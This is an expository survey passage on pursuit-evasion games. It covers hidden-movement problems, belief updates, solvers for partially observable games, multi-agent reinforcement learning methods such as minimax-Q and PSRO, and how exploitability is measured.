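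### Hiding and moving

Isaacs posed the best-known problem with hidden movement in his 1965 book. A princess and a monster are in a dark room whose shape both know. The princess can move as she likes. The monster moves at a fixed speed and catches her when it comes within a small distance of her. Neither learns anything about the other's position until the capture, which the monster tries to reach as soon as possible and the princess tries to delay.

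The problem stayed open until the mathematician Shmuel Gal solved it in the late 1970s. *Problems of search and pursuit of unmanned aerial vehicles* (2023) credits him with the solution for a rectangular area. The princess should go to a random point, stay there for a while, then go to another chosen independently of the first, and so on. The monster should divide the room into many narrow strips, then repeatedly pick one at random and search it.

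The princess must choose carefully how long to stop in each place. If she stays too long, the monster can search the room systematically. If she moves too often, she risks running into it on the way. A game with 25 boxes shows why moving helps. A seeker that opens a new box each turn takes 13 turns on average to find a hider that stays put. If the hider could jump to a random box before every turn, each search would succeed with probability 1/25, and the average would be 25 turns.

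Exact solutions are rare even for simpler shapes. Steve Alpern and Mikhail Zelikin independently solved the game on a circle, but the game on a straight line has no known exact solution. On a line of length 1, a monster with speed 1 can sweep from a randomly chosen end and catch the princess in at most 0.75 time units on average. More complicated mixed strategies cut this by about 8.6%, but nobody knows whether any strategy does better.

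On a grid, the pursuer does better when the players cannot see each other. On the 5 by 5 board with rests, an evader that sees the pursuer is never caught, but one that cannot see it is eventually caught even if the pursuer moves at random. No two cells are more than eight steps apart, and the pursuer picks among at most five moves each turn, so it has a chance of at least (1/5)⁸ of reaching whatever cell the evader will occupy eight turns from now. The same is true of every later block of eight turns, so the expected time to capture is finite. Good strategies make it much shorter.

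In a few games where the seeker cannot see the hider, the seeker can still guarantee a catch. Britnell and Wildon (2012), in *Finding a princess in a palace*, study a princess who moves to a neighbouring room every night and a prince who may check any one room each day. If there are 17 rooms in a row, he is certain to find her within 30 days by checking rooms 2 to 16 in order and then rooms 16 to 2. If she starts in an even-numbered room, their room numbers are always both even or both odd on the way up, so she cannot slip past him. If she starts in an odd-numbered room, checking room 16 twice makes their room numbers match in this way, and he catches her on the way down.

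Britnell and Wildon prove that the seeker has a search plan guaranteed to work only if the palace has no loops and does not contain a particular branching layout. A grid with at least two rows and two columns has loops, so for every fixed search plan the hider has some route that avoids it. The seeker can still make capture likely, but cannot guarantee it by a given day.

### What a player can work out about an unseen opponent

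A game is partially observable when the players lack some information about the state. A player can then keep a belief, a probability for each possible state given everything the player has seen and done.

Suppose a pursuer sees the evader in the centre of the 5 by 5 board and then loses sight of it. If the evader is equally likely to stay put or move one cell in any of the four directions, after one turn it has a 20% chance of being in each of five cells. After two turns the pursuer's belief covers 13 cells, with 20% on the centre, 8% on each of the eight cells around it and 4% on each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. If a camera shows that the centre is empty, the pursuer removes that 20% and divides the other probabilities by 0.8, which makes them 10% and 5%.

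The pursuers in *R2PS* update their belief about the evader's position in this way. Two pursuers, who can see no farther than two steps, chase an evader that sees everything and knows their next moves. The pursuers know where the evader starts, and they win if one of them gets next to it within 128 steps. Two policies use the exact distance table from the fully visible game. One prepares for the worst cell the evader could be in, and the other averages over the belief.

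Averaging over the cells where the evader might be worked better than preparing for the worst cell on all ten maps. Over 500 games per map, it raised the pursuers' success rate from 59% to 78% on a 10 by 10 grid and from 44% to 63% on the Scotland Yard map. Pursuers who prepare for the worst cell are too cautious when the evader could be almost anywhere, and they sometimes just wait. Pursuers using the averaging policy caught the evader every time once they could see more than five steps.

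The probabilities in this calculation depend on how the evader moves, and *R2PS* assumes that it moves at random, which a clever evader does not. When the trained pursuers used the evader's true policy instead, their success rate against an evader trained to beat them rose from 73% to 99% on the Scotland Yard map, and from 23% to 54% on a map of the Bund in Shanghai. On the Hollywood map it rose only from 10% to 13%, so a more accurate belief is not always enough.

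Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, explain why single-agent planning methods are hard to extend to these games. A single agent facing an uncertain world can compute its belief from the rules of that world. In a game, the belief also depends on the opponent's policy, which the solver is still trying to find. Becker and Sunberg also note that a single-agent planner can always find a best policy that doesn't randomize, so it cannot solve a game like the 2 by 2 chase, whose only equilibria are in mixed strategies.

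One response is to infer the opponent's policy during play. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) does this in a chase among buildings, where two pursuers must infer how many steps of reasoning the evader uses. One pursuer flies above the roofs and has a wide view. The other flies at the evader's height and sees less, but it can look into places that the roofs hide from above. Only the lower pursuer can capture the evader. The pursuers share everything they see, so they count as one player. Their choice of policy affects both where they will be and what they will see next.

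### Why hidden games are so hard to solve

If both players see the board, the best move depends only on the current state, which on a 2 by 2 board is one of 16 pairs of positions. If they cannot see each other, the best move can depend on everything a player has done and seen. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2 by 2 hidden chase as a test, in which each player has four moves and can receive six different observations. A player can therefore have up to 24 combinations of move and observation at each step, and up to 331,776 different histories after four steps.

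Planning with partial observation is PSPACE-hard even against an opponent with a fixed policy, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. It is harder still when both players adapt to each other. If only one side lacks information, as in *R2PS*, the other side has no beliefs to track.

Counterfactual regret minimization is a common way around the circular beliefs. It adjusts both players' policies together by playing the game against itself many times. For each history a player could have, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much more each move would have scored than the policy it used. Moves with the largest positive totals become more likely on the next pass. In the 2 by 2 chase, if the pursuer favours one cell, the evader shifts to the other, and the pursuer then shifts too. The two policies may keep changing,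 but in a zero-sum game their averages approach an equilibrium. The drawback is that the standard version goes through every history.

### Solvers tested on hidden pursuit

Escudie and colleagues convert a game with hidden information into one that dynamic programming can handle. In the new game, each player picks a rule that gives a move for every history it could have at that point, rather than a single move. The state is the joint probability distribution over positions and histories that these rules produce. The researchers prove that this conversion preserves the value and the equilibria of the original game. Their algorithm improves its estimates at only a sample of the new game's states.

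The tests used a 2 by 2 board and two versions of a 3 by 3 board. Each player sees the other only from a neighbouring cell. The evader loses up to 100 points when caught, and play continues afterwards. Every solver did well with a horizon of two steps. With a horizon of four steps, one older solver exceeded the two-hour limit on all three boards, and another ran out of memory on all three.

The best version of the new algorithm finished, with an exploitability of 1 point on the 2 by 2 board and 6 and 0 points on the 3 by 3 boards. Without pruning, which discards less useful parts of the calculation, exploitability was 37, 95 and 6 points. However, pruning weakens the mathematical guarantee. These boards are also smaller than almost any that researchers use with full sight, and a horizon of four steps is short even for boards this small.

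Becker and Sunberg instead accept approximate beliefs so that they can handle a much larger state space. They test this on a game of tag played on a continuous plane rather than a grid. The pursuer and the evader start at random points in a square with sides of 0.5, and both can move in six evenly spaced directions. At each step, each player learns only which quadrant the other is in, such as ahead and to the left. The pursuer earns 1 point and the evader loses 1 when the distance between them falls to 0.1.

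Their solver represents each belief by 100 sampled positions, called particles, and looks five steps ahead. It runs 1,000 iterations of a version of counterfactual regret minimization that samples the opponent's moves. The resulting policies were highly random, which the authors interpret as both players deceiving each other. They repeated the calculation 100 times and estimated exploitability by having a single-agent planner search for the best reply. That planner is approximate, so the true exploitability may be higher.

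The paper also proves that the error does not depend directly on the number of states, although it calls its bounds extremely loose. The number of steps is the limiting factor because the computation grows exponentially with it. The random starting positions also make the chase easier to finish. Two random points in the square are within 0.1 of each other about one time in ten, so some games begin with the players already in capture range.

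Players that each run their own solver can disagree about which equilibrium they are in. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows a chase in which the pursuer computes that the evader will turn right at the boundary, while the evader computes a plan to turn left. This can happen because the solver finds only local equilibria, which are stable against small changes but not necessarily large ones. Exact solutions of a zero-sum game would avoid the problem, because any equilibrium policy for one player is a best response to any equilibrium policy for the other. Running the calculation several times and keeping the different answers makes the mistake less likely.

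The board game Scotland Yard is the largest hidden chase that a program plays well. One player, Mr X, moves around a map of London by taxi, bus and underground, and the detectives have 24 rounds to catch him. They see which type of transport he uses every round but see his position only in certain rounds. Many papers on pursuit use the map without these rules. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, for example, both sides see everything.

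*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that plays the full game of Scotland Yard, as well as chess, Go and poker. The program assigns probabilities to what each side could know, searches ahead with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, and uses a neural network to estimate the value of positions where the search stops. It was tested against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, which guesses where Mr X might be and then searches as if the guess were certain. This is fast but undervalues moves that hide or reveal information, and more computation does not necessarily bring PimBot closer to an equilibrium.

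Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, using 400 simulations per move against PimBot's 10 million. PimBot played no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million. This modest lead doesn't show how close either program is to perfect play. On a small purpose-built map where exploitability could be calculated exactly, Student of Games became less exploitable as it trained and searched more. Its method has to list every hidden situation that fits the public information, which is manageable when the main unknown is one player's position on a map of about 200 points.

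Programs have since made much more progress in other games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, which runs on consumer hardware and is the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat the most successful human player in the history of Stratego, a board game in which each side's pieces are hidden from the other. Neither game is a chase, and beating the best human does not show how close a program is to an equilibrium. Solvers can still calculate that distance on 3 by 3 boards, but both of these games are vastly larger.

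## How do agents learn to chase and evade?

The solvers above need the rules of the game in advance, but a reinforcement learning agent can learn to play without them. Against an opponent that never changes, the agent faces an ordinary one-player problem. If the opponent also learns, a move that worked early in training may fail later, and both players can keep cycling through strategies without improving. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

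### An opponent that keeps changing

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, shows the difficulty in its simplest form. The learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and move a. This is its estimate of the total discounted reward from making that move and playing well afterwards. After each move the learner observes a reward r and a new state s′, and updates one entry:

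Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The maximum is over the moves b available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The table converges to the true values if the rest of the world responds with fixed probabilities, the learner keeps trying every move in every state, and α shrinks slowly enough.

In the 2 by 2 chase with simultaneous moves, the pursuer catches the evader when one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Suppose the pursuer keeps one value for each direction and uses a discount factor γ of 0.9. Against an evader that always goes clockwise, it learns a value of 1 for anticlockwise, which captures the evader immediately, and 0.9 for clockwise, which delays the capture by one round.

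The evader now learns to go anticlockwise. The pursuer's preferred move fails every time, but each failure lowers that move's entry by only 1%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.99. The entry drops below 0.9 only after 11 failures. The pursuer then switches to clockwise and catches the evader at once, the evader learns to switch back, and the cycle repeats. Each player keeps improving against the opponent it has just met, but neither gets closer to the equilibrium, which is to choose at random.

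### Learning as if alone

An independent learner runs ordinary Q-learning and treats the other players as part of the environment. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a grid with hunters that learned and prey that moved at random. A hunter could see the relative position of the nearest prey within a limited distance. It chose each move with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/T), where a lower temperature T makes the move with the highest Q-value more likely.

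Independent hunters caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. When one hunter could make a capture alone, sharing policies or past experience with a second hunter sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Sharing what they saw helped hunters only if they could see far enough. Short-sighted hunters trained more slowly when they shared sightings, because a hunter that spotted prey could not stay with it long enough for the other to learn to catch up.

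Independent learning struggled when a capture required two hunters. With two prey on the board, each hunter tended to go straight for one, and the pair failed whenever they picked different prey. A hunter could not tell whether its partner was beside it or far away, so the same move sometimes earned a reward and sometimes a penalty, and performance kept fluctuating.

Tan then let each hunter see its partner. These hunters learned more slowly at first, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents a hunter tracks, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. This happened even with a single prey, where walking towards it might seem enough. Tan expected learning to be much slower if the prey knew how to escape.

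More than thirty years later, Atif and Atif (2026) revisited the comparison in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, with two predators and two prey that all learn. In one version, each agent had its own table. In the other, a team shared a table over all 25 combinations of its two members' moves. One predator could capture prey alone, so teamwork was optional. The agents trained for 200,000 games on each of two boards, 5 by 5 and 8 by 8.

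The shared table made the agents worse in both roles and on both boards, and predators using it coordinated no more than independent ones. Each predator averaged over its partner's possible moves. When both predators instead took the best joint move in the table, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on the small board, but only with unlimited stamina. This didn't help on the larger board, because the predators in most cases had never tried the best joint move there.

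The larger board had 11.3 million states, compared with about 280,000 on the smaller one. The agents reached only about half of the larger board's states, and most of those only once or twice. Every entry started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried moves tied for best and the tie-breaking rule decided which method won. Atif and Atif recommend checking how much of the state space the agents have covered before trusting this kind of comparison.

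### Learning the whole table of replies

Independent Q-learning goes stale because each entry averages over whatever the opponent happened to be doing. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed a table with a separate entry for each of the opponent's moves o. His method, minimax-Q, uses this update:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γ V(s′)]

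V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The sum is over the learner's own moves a, and π is its mixed strategy in state s. V(s) is the most the learner can guarantee itself against an opponent that replies as well as possible. In the 2 by 2 chase, the entry for "pursuer anticlockwise, evader clockwise" is 1 however often the evader makes that move, so the table stays correct when the evader changes its habits. As the table becomes accurate, the strategy approaches even odds and V approaches 0.909, the exact value from the previous section.

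This method is Shapley's value iteration, except that it learns from experience instead of being given the rules of the game. The learner has to solve a linear program after every move, and it has to see which move its opponent made.

Littman tested the method on a small version of soccer. The game is not a chase, but the defender has to get in the attacker's way. Two players on a 4 by 5 grid choose moves simultaneously, and the game carries them out in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's cell stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A clever defender can block any attacker that doesn't randomize, so ordinary Q-learning is at an inherent disadvantage because it finds policies without randomness.

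Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. One of each pair practised against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a learner of its own kind. He then froze their policies and, for each one, trained a new Q-learner to beat it.

| Method | Practised against | Games won against a hand-written player | Games won against its challenger |
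|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random moves | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random moves | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 76.3% | 0% |

All four won more than 99% of their games against random moves. The Q-learner that trained against another Q-learner also did best against the hand-written player, because it happened to find a defence that stopped that player completely, but its challenger still won every game. The minimax-Q players were far harder to exploit, but they had not finished learning either, since an equilibrium player would have broken even with its challenger.

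In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not prove at the time that minimax-Q converges, but later did so with Csaba Szepesvári. He also accepts a criticism of the experiment, that a learner finds out only about the states its opponent lets it reach, so an uncooperative opponent can keep it from learning about most of the game. He prefers the guarantees of a later algorithm, R-Max, which builds a model of the game and assumes the highest possible reward in any state it has rarely visited. This draws the learner towards unfamiliar states, and it makes at most a polynomial number of poor moves.

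### Training against a population

Tables become impractical on larger boards, and players often cannot see each other's moves. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, but a network that trains only against its opponent's latest version can still cycle through the same strategies. One remedy is to train against older versions as well.

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, has each player best-respond to the average of its opponent's past moves. In a single-round version of the 2 by 2 chase, each player keeps switching between moves, but repeats each one for longer and longer before switching. The share of clockwise moves approaches half for both players, so their average play, rather than their current moves, approaches the equilibrium, as in counterfactual regret minimization.

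Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalized this idea as policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. An oracle here is a policy trained to be an approximate best response. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player a list containing one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play every policy on the pursuer's list against every policy on the evader's list, and record the average rewards in a table.
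3. Treat the table as a small game of its own and compute a meta-strategy for each player, meaning the odds with which it picks each policy on its list.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. These opponents are frozen, so ordinary reinforcement learning works.
5. Add the new policies to the lists, fill in the missing table entries and go back to step 3.

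The rule in step 3 determines the learning method. If it gives every older policy equal odds, the method is fictitious play. Always selecting the newest finished policy is iterated best response, and always selecting the policy still in training is independent learning. If the odds come from an equilibrium of the small game, the result is an older method called double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium of the full two-player game but may have to list every policy first. Lanctot and colleagues give every policy at least a small chance of selection so that a new policy doesn't train against only a few opponents.

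The 2 by 2 chase shows how the method works and one of its weaknesses. Random moves are already the equilibrium there, so suppose instead that both lists start with "always clockwise" and that every new policy is deterministic. The pursuer adds "always anticlockwise", and the evader responds by adding the same policy. At the equilibrium of this small game, each player chooses between its two policies with equal probability, and the value for the pursuer is 0.5.

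The pursuer now trains against an evader that picks a direction at the start and keeps to it. The best reply is to go anticlockwise first. If the evader survives, it must be moving anticlockwise, and the pursuer catches it in the next round by going clockwise. This earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. A player that draws one fixed policy per game reveals that policy after a single move. To stay unpredictable for ten rounds by mixing fixed sequences, it would need all 1,024 possible sequences.

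Lanctot and colleagues suspected a similar cause for one of their results. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, PSRO improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, which learns odds for each situation. Neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable, but PSRO won more against fixed opponents.

### Players that only know each other

The same 2017 paper measured how far independent learners depend on the particular player they trained with. Its main test was laser tag on a grid, where two players see only part of the map and fire beams at each other. Two hits send a player to a new starting point and earn the shooter one point. The target loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum.

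Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed. They matched player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and recorded their combined score over 100 games. The proportional loss from playing with a partner from a different run is (D − O)/D, where D is the average score for pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs. The researchers called this effect joint policy correlation.

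Players that train together can overfit to each other's habits. On a small map where the players could see almost everything, pairs that had trained together scored 30.44 points, while pairs from different runs scored 20.03, or 34.2% less. On a larger map the scores were 20.15 and 5.71, a drop of 71.7%. All runs on the same map used the same algorithm and rules, so the drop came from overfitting. It almost vanished in two other grid games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, probably because neither game required the players to respond to each other.

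The researchers also used a faster version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. This cut the loss to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the larger one. Scores between players that had trained together fell slightly, from 30.44 to 28.20 on the small map and from 20.15 to 18.72 on the larger one. Five levels worked almost as well as ten.

These results are from 2017 and do not show that independent learning always fails. Atif and Atif's review of later work notes that independent learners with deep networks are often competitive with more elaborate methods. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) covers PSRO variants for large games and for teams, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce how much play training requires.

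Other work returns to plain self-play and adds a reward for unpredictability. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start from this approach in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, with the standard algorithm proximal policy optimization.

The 2 by 2 chase shows why the extra reward helps. Suppose the evader goes clockwise with probability 60% in one round, and both players return to the equilibrium afterwards. Going anticlockwise is then worth 0.927 to the pursuer, and going clockwise is worth 0.891. An ordinary learner would move towards always going anticlockwise, giving the evader a reason to switch. If the reward for unpredictability has a weight of 0.1, the pursuer's best policy follows the same formula as Tan's hunters with T = 0.1, and it goes anticlockwise only 59% of the time. Because both players overreact less, the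 cycles die down.

In games whose equilibrium is not uniform, the extra reward pulls players away from the equilibrium. A newer version therefore pulls each policy towards a moving average of its past versions, which made the policies less exploitable on several benchmarks.

A beginner may also rarely reach the situations that matter, so Lanier and colleagues start some training games in the middle, from positions recorded in competent play. They tested this on small card games in which a player has to walk across a grid to make each choice. The walking makes the games much longer, but exploitability remains easy to calculate. With the same computing budget, the new starts let self-play solve games that were much harder to explore.

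Starting training games in the middle can mislead players when information is hidden. In a hidden chase, for example, a pursuer that trains mostly from positions with the evader in a corner will look in corners too often. Telling the network whether a game started normally or in the middle fixes this by letting it learn separate beliefs for the two cases.

### One network for many maps

All of these methods train for a fixed game, and adding a wall or closing a street changes the game. Earlier systems for pursuit on maps, such as Grasper, train a pursuer on varied exits and starting positions, then fine-tune it with PSRO once the actual game is known. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* instead trains a single network on many maps and uses it on new ones without further training.

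The researchers first solve each training map with the backward method described earlier, which gives an exact policy for both sides. The network then learns to pursue by playing against the exact evader, and to evade by playing against the exact pursuers. Because these opponents never change, the learning target stays fixed. An equilibrium evader also has few habits to exploit, so learning to catch it should teach skills that carry over.

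The network's input gives the shortest-path distance from every point on the map to every player. Unlike coordinates, these distances mean the same thing on any map. Pursuers choose their moves one after another, each taking into account the moves already chosen, so the network doesn't need a separate output for every combination of moves.

The training minimizes the average of

−Q(s, a) + τ log π(s, a) − β log π(s, g)

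where a is a move drawn from the network's policy π. The first term favours moves with a high estimated reward, and the second favours unpredictability, with weight τ. The third is the guidance term, in which g is the exact policy's move for the network's own side. It is large when the network gives that move a low probability. The researchers set β to 0.1 in the main experiments.

Guidance solves two problems. The first is that a beginner almost never catches a perfect evader, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. The second, more fundamental problem is that in some games an exploitable policy can earn the same reward as a sound one against an equilibrium opponent. *R2PS* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where every policy, including "always rock", earns the same against an opponent that plays each option a third of the time. Similarly, in the 2 by 2 chase, a pursuer that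 always goes clockwise earns the full 0.909 against the equilibrium evader, although a different evader could escape it forever.

The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. The network learned more slowly without guidance, and ended up clearly worse with guidance alone, which amounts to copying the exact policy. Replacing the distances with coordinates caused a large drop in performance on new maps.

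### Results on maps the network had never seen

The training set came from 76 computer-generated dungeon maps, each converted into a smaller and a larger graph. The researchers report that training for 30,000 games took about 50 hours on two graphics processors. They tested the network on ten other maps, mostly of real streets, with 500 games on each. In each game, two pursuers had 128 steps to get one of them next to the evader. The table shows five of these ten maps.

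| Map | Learned pursuers catch the exact evader | Steps the exact evader lasts against exact pursuers | Steps the learned evader lasts against exact pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 grid | 100% | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| Scotland Yard | 99% | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Big Ben, London | 91% | 27.9 | 21.6 |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 25.6 | 20.0 |
| The Bund, Shanghai | 60% | 25.3 | 20.6 |

The learned pursuers did far better than the shortest-path strategy on every map except the open grid, but on the hardest maps the evader still escaped in about four games out of ten. Across the ten maps, the learned evader lasted 77% to 97% as long as the exact evader. On enlarged versions of eight of the maps, with roughly 600 to 1,100 points, the same pursuers caught the exact evader in 54% to 99% of games.

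With two pursuers, a trained network saves little time because the exact method is already fast. With three, the exact method can take hours, so the network saves much more. The researchers also trained a network for six pursuers, three of whom had to be next to the evader at once. It succeeded in 85% to 100% of games against an evader built from the exact two-pursuer solutions.

The learned policy also performed better when the rules for chases with two pursuers changed to require both, instead of one, to be next to the evader. On the Hollywood map, the exact pursuers kept 4.7% of their successes, while the learned pursuers kept 93.6%. The exact policy is optimal only for the rule it was solved under, so it treats a position as finished as soon as one pursuer is next to the evader.

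The learned pursuers also won more often than the exact pursuers on a highly connected graph where two pursuers cannot guarantee a capture. They caught the exact evader in 44% of games, while the exact pursuers, which do not randomize, caught it in 10%.

Policies trained with PSRO directly on each test map did worse than the general network. Its pursuers caught the PSRO evaders in every game. The PSRO pursuers caught the general network's evader in 77% to 100% of games, but took longer than the exact pursuers on almost every map.

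The comparison with Grasper used five pursuers, eight exits and a limit of ten steps. The network trained with the exit-blocking heuristic instead of an exact solution. Without training on the test maps, it succeeded in 63.7% of games on the 10 by 10 grid and 65.2% on the Scotland Yard map. Grasper and two other PSRO-based methods started with much lower success rates. After ten minutes of fine-tuning, only Grasper matched it, and only on the Scotland Yard map.

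However, the figures for the rival methods come from Grasper's paper, and the researchers could not reproduce its rule for excluding games that were too easy or too hard. They instead excluded only games that one side clearly could not win. The starting positions therefore differ, so a small gap between the methods would mean little.

Later work applied the same training to pursuers with limited sight (*R2PS*) or relied on search during play (Kumar and colleagues). The search needs new exact solutions for every map, whereas the network needs only new distances. But training the network requires a solver, which limits the method to games that have one. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* suggests that PSRO could supply approximate solutions for other games but does not test this.

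## How can one tell whether a learned player is good?

The simplest measure of a learned player is how often it wins, but its win rate also depends on the opponent and the rules. On the 5 by 5 board with rests, an evader can escape forever just by sitting still and sidestepping. With diagonal moves, the pursuer can always win. A perfect record for the evader in the first case, or the pursuer in the second, is therefore weak evidence of skill.

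Weak opponents inflate win rates too. Littman's soccer players almost always beat an opponent that moved at random, and this includes the two players that lost every game to opponents trained to beat them. A training partner is a particularly poor test, because each player has mostly seen the situations that the other creates. In the 2 by 2 chase, an evader that always moves clockwise is never caught by a pursuer that does the same, but any pursuer that goes the other way catches it in the first round.

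A more informative test is how much an opponent could gain if it knew the player's policy and prepared for it. Exploitability measures this.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Let J(μ, ν) be the pursuer's expected reward when pursuer policy μ plays evader policy ν, and let V* be the game value. In a zero-sum game:

exploitability of μ = V* − min over ν′ of J(μ, ν′)

exploitability of ν = max over μ′ of J(μ′, ν) − V*

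Each line compares the game value with the result against a best response. The sum of the two is called NashConv:

NashConv(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of J(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of J(μ, ν′)

NashConv is zero exactly when the two policies form an equilibrium. A researcher can calculate it without solving the game because the game value cancels out.

Suppose the evader in the 2 by 2 chase goes clockwise 70% of the time. A pursuer that knows this always goes anticlockwise and makes a capture with probability 0.7 in each round. Otherwise the players face the same choice again, one round later. The pursuer's reward W therefore satisfies

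W = 0.7 + 0.3γW, which gives W = 0.7/(1 − 0.3γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.959, compared with a game value of 0.909, so the evader's exploitability is 0.050.

That is large for an evader in this game, although the scale runs from 0 to 1. Even an evader that always goes clockwise, and so loses in the first round, has an exploitability of only 0.091, and the 70% evader's is more than half of that. Against a prepared pursuer, the 70% evader has a 2.7% chance of surviving three rounds, compared with 12.5% at the equilibrium. A pursuer's exploitability can be as high as 0.909, so the same figure means different things for the two roles.

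Papers also differ in how they use the term "exploitability". *OpenSpiel* (2019), *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) define it as NashConv divided by the number of players. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls NashConv itself "total exploitability". *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses "exploitability" for the largest gain that any one player could make by changing strategy alone, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) calls the Nash gap.

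Whether one uses the sum, the average or the maximum of the two players' possible gains can decide whether the pair passes a test. Suppose the 70% evader plays a pursuer that goes clockwise 60% of the time. The pursuer's reward is 0.895. The pursuer could raise this to 0.959 by always going anticlockwise, a gain of 0.064. The evader could cut it to 0.870 by always going clockwise, a gain of 0.025. The sum of the gains is 0.089, the average is 0.045 and the maximum is 0.064. With a tolerance of 0.05, the pair passes if the test uses the average and fails if it uses the sum or the maximum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tries to reproduce published results, therefore converts every figure to the average before comparing them.

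Low exploitability guarantees less in games that are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the result between two players can differ from the game value by at most the larger of their exploitabilities. Murphy gives a small matrix game that is not zero-sum and has a single equilibrium. It also has another pair of moves from which neither player can gain more than one point by switching alone, yet the rewards there are very different from those at the equilibrium. A chase that penalizes both players for using fuel could have the same problem.

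### Exact answers on small boards

Value iteration finds the exact best response to a frozen policy. A 10 by 10 board with simultaneous moves has 10,000 pairs of positions, each with at most 25 combinations of moves, so one pass takes at most 250,000 look-ups. Checking a policy therefore takes much less computation than solving the game, which requires solving a linear program for every pair.

Bergerault and colleagues use this method on a game of tag on a 2 by 3 board. One player is the tagger, and the players swap roles when they collide. Both players move at the same time, each in one of four directions, and the discount factor is 0.8. The tagger receives a constant penalty, and either player loses points for trying to leave the board.

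The researchers studied how exploitable a player becomes when it learns by copying an expert. For the expert, they calculated an equilibrium of the game with a small added reward for unpredictability. They made 400 imperfect copies by adding different amounts of noise to the expert's moves. For each copy, they calculated the exact best responses and the imitation error, which is how much the copy's move probabilities differ from the expert's in the states the expert visits.

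The Nash gap tended to grow with the imitation error. This trend comes partly from the plotting method. Each point on the curve is the largest gap found at or below that error, so the curve can never fall.

The experiment also tested a theoretical upper bound on the Nash gap:

(2nε + δ)/(1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of players, ε is the imitation error, and δ, between 0 and 2, measures how far a best response can shift when the opponent is an imperfect copy. The bound held, but it is very loose. With two players, γ = 0.8 and an error of 0.1, it is at least 10. The theory assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 10 at this γ, and the bound gives no information when the error is 0.1 or more. Bergerault and colleagues say that such a worst-case bound need not be tight in a toy game.

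More importantly, they prove that even a perfect copy can be highly exploitable. If the expert's games cover every state, a player that matches the expert's moves is as safe as the expert. If some states never come up, the copy has no examples from them, and an opponent can steer the game towards them. The proof uses a game with shared rewards, but the same could happen in a chase. An expert evader never runs into a dead end, so its games contain no examples of how to finish a chase in one. A pursuer trained on those games may play badly there, and an evader that knows this can deliberately enter one. Testing the copy on more games between experts would not reveal the problem.

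### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Exact best responses become impractical to compute on large boards and in games with hidden information, where the calculation must cover every possible course of play. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a version of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and other versions have about 10¹⁶⁰. The alternative is to freeze the player and train an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. Littman's challengers in the soccer experiment were an early example.

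No trained opponent can do better on average than a best response, so the trained opponent's average result against the player gives a lower bound on the player's exploitability. A high bound proves that the player has a weakness, but a low one can mean either that the player is strong or that the opponent is weak.

Timbers and colleagues' attacker searches ahead using a neural network trained against the frozen player. It has access to the player's policy but not its cards, so it samples possible cards with the probabilities implied by the policy and the game so far. Likewise, in a chase where positions are hidden, an attacker that could see the player's position would overstate how exploitable the player is.

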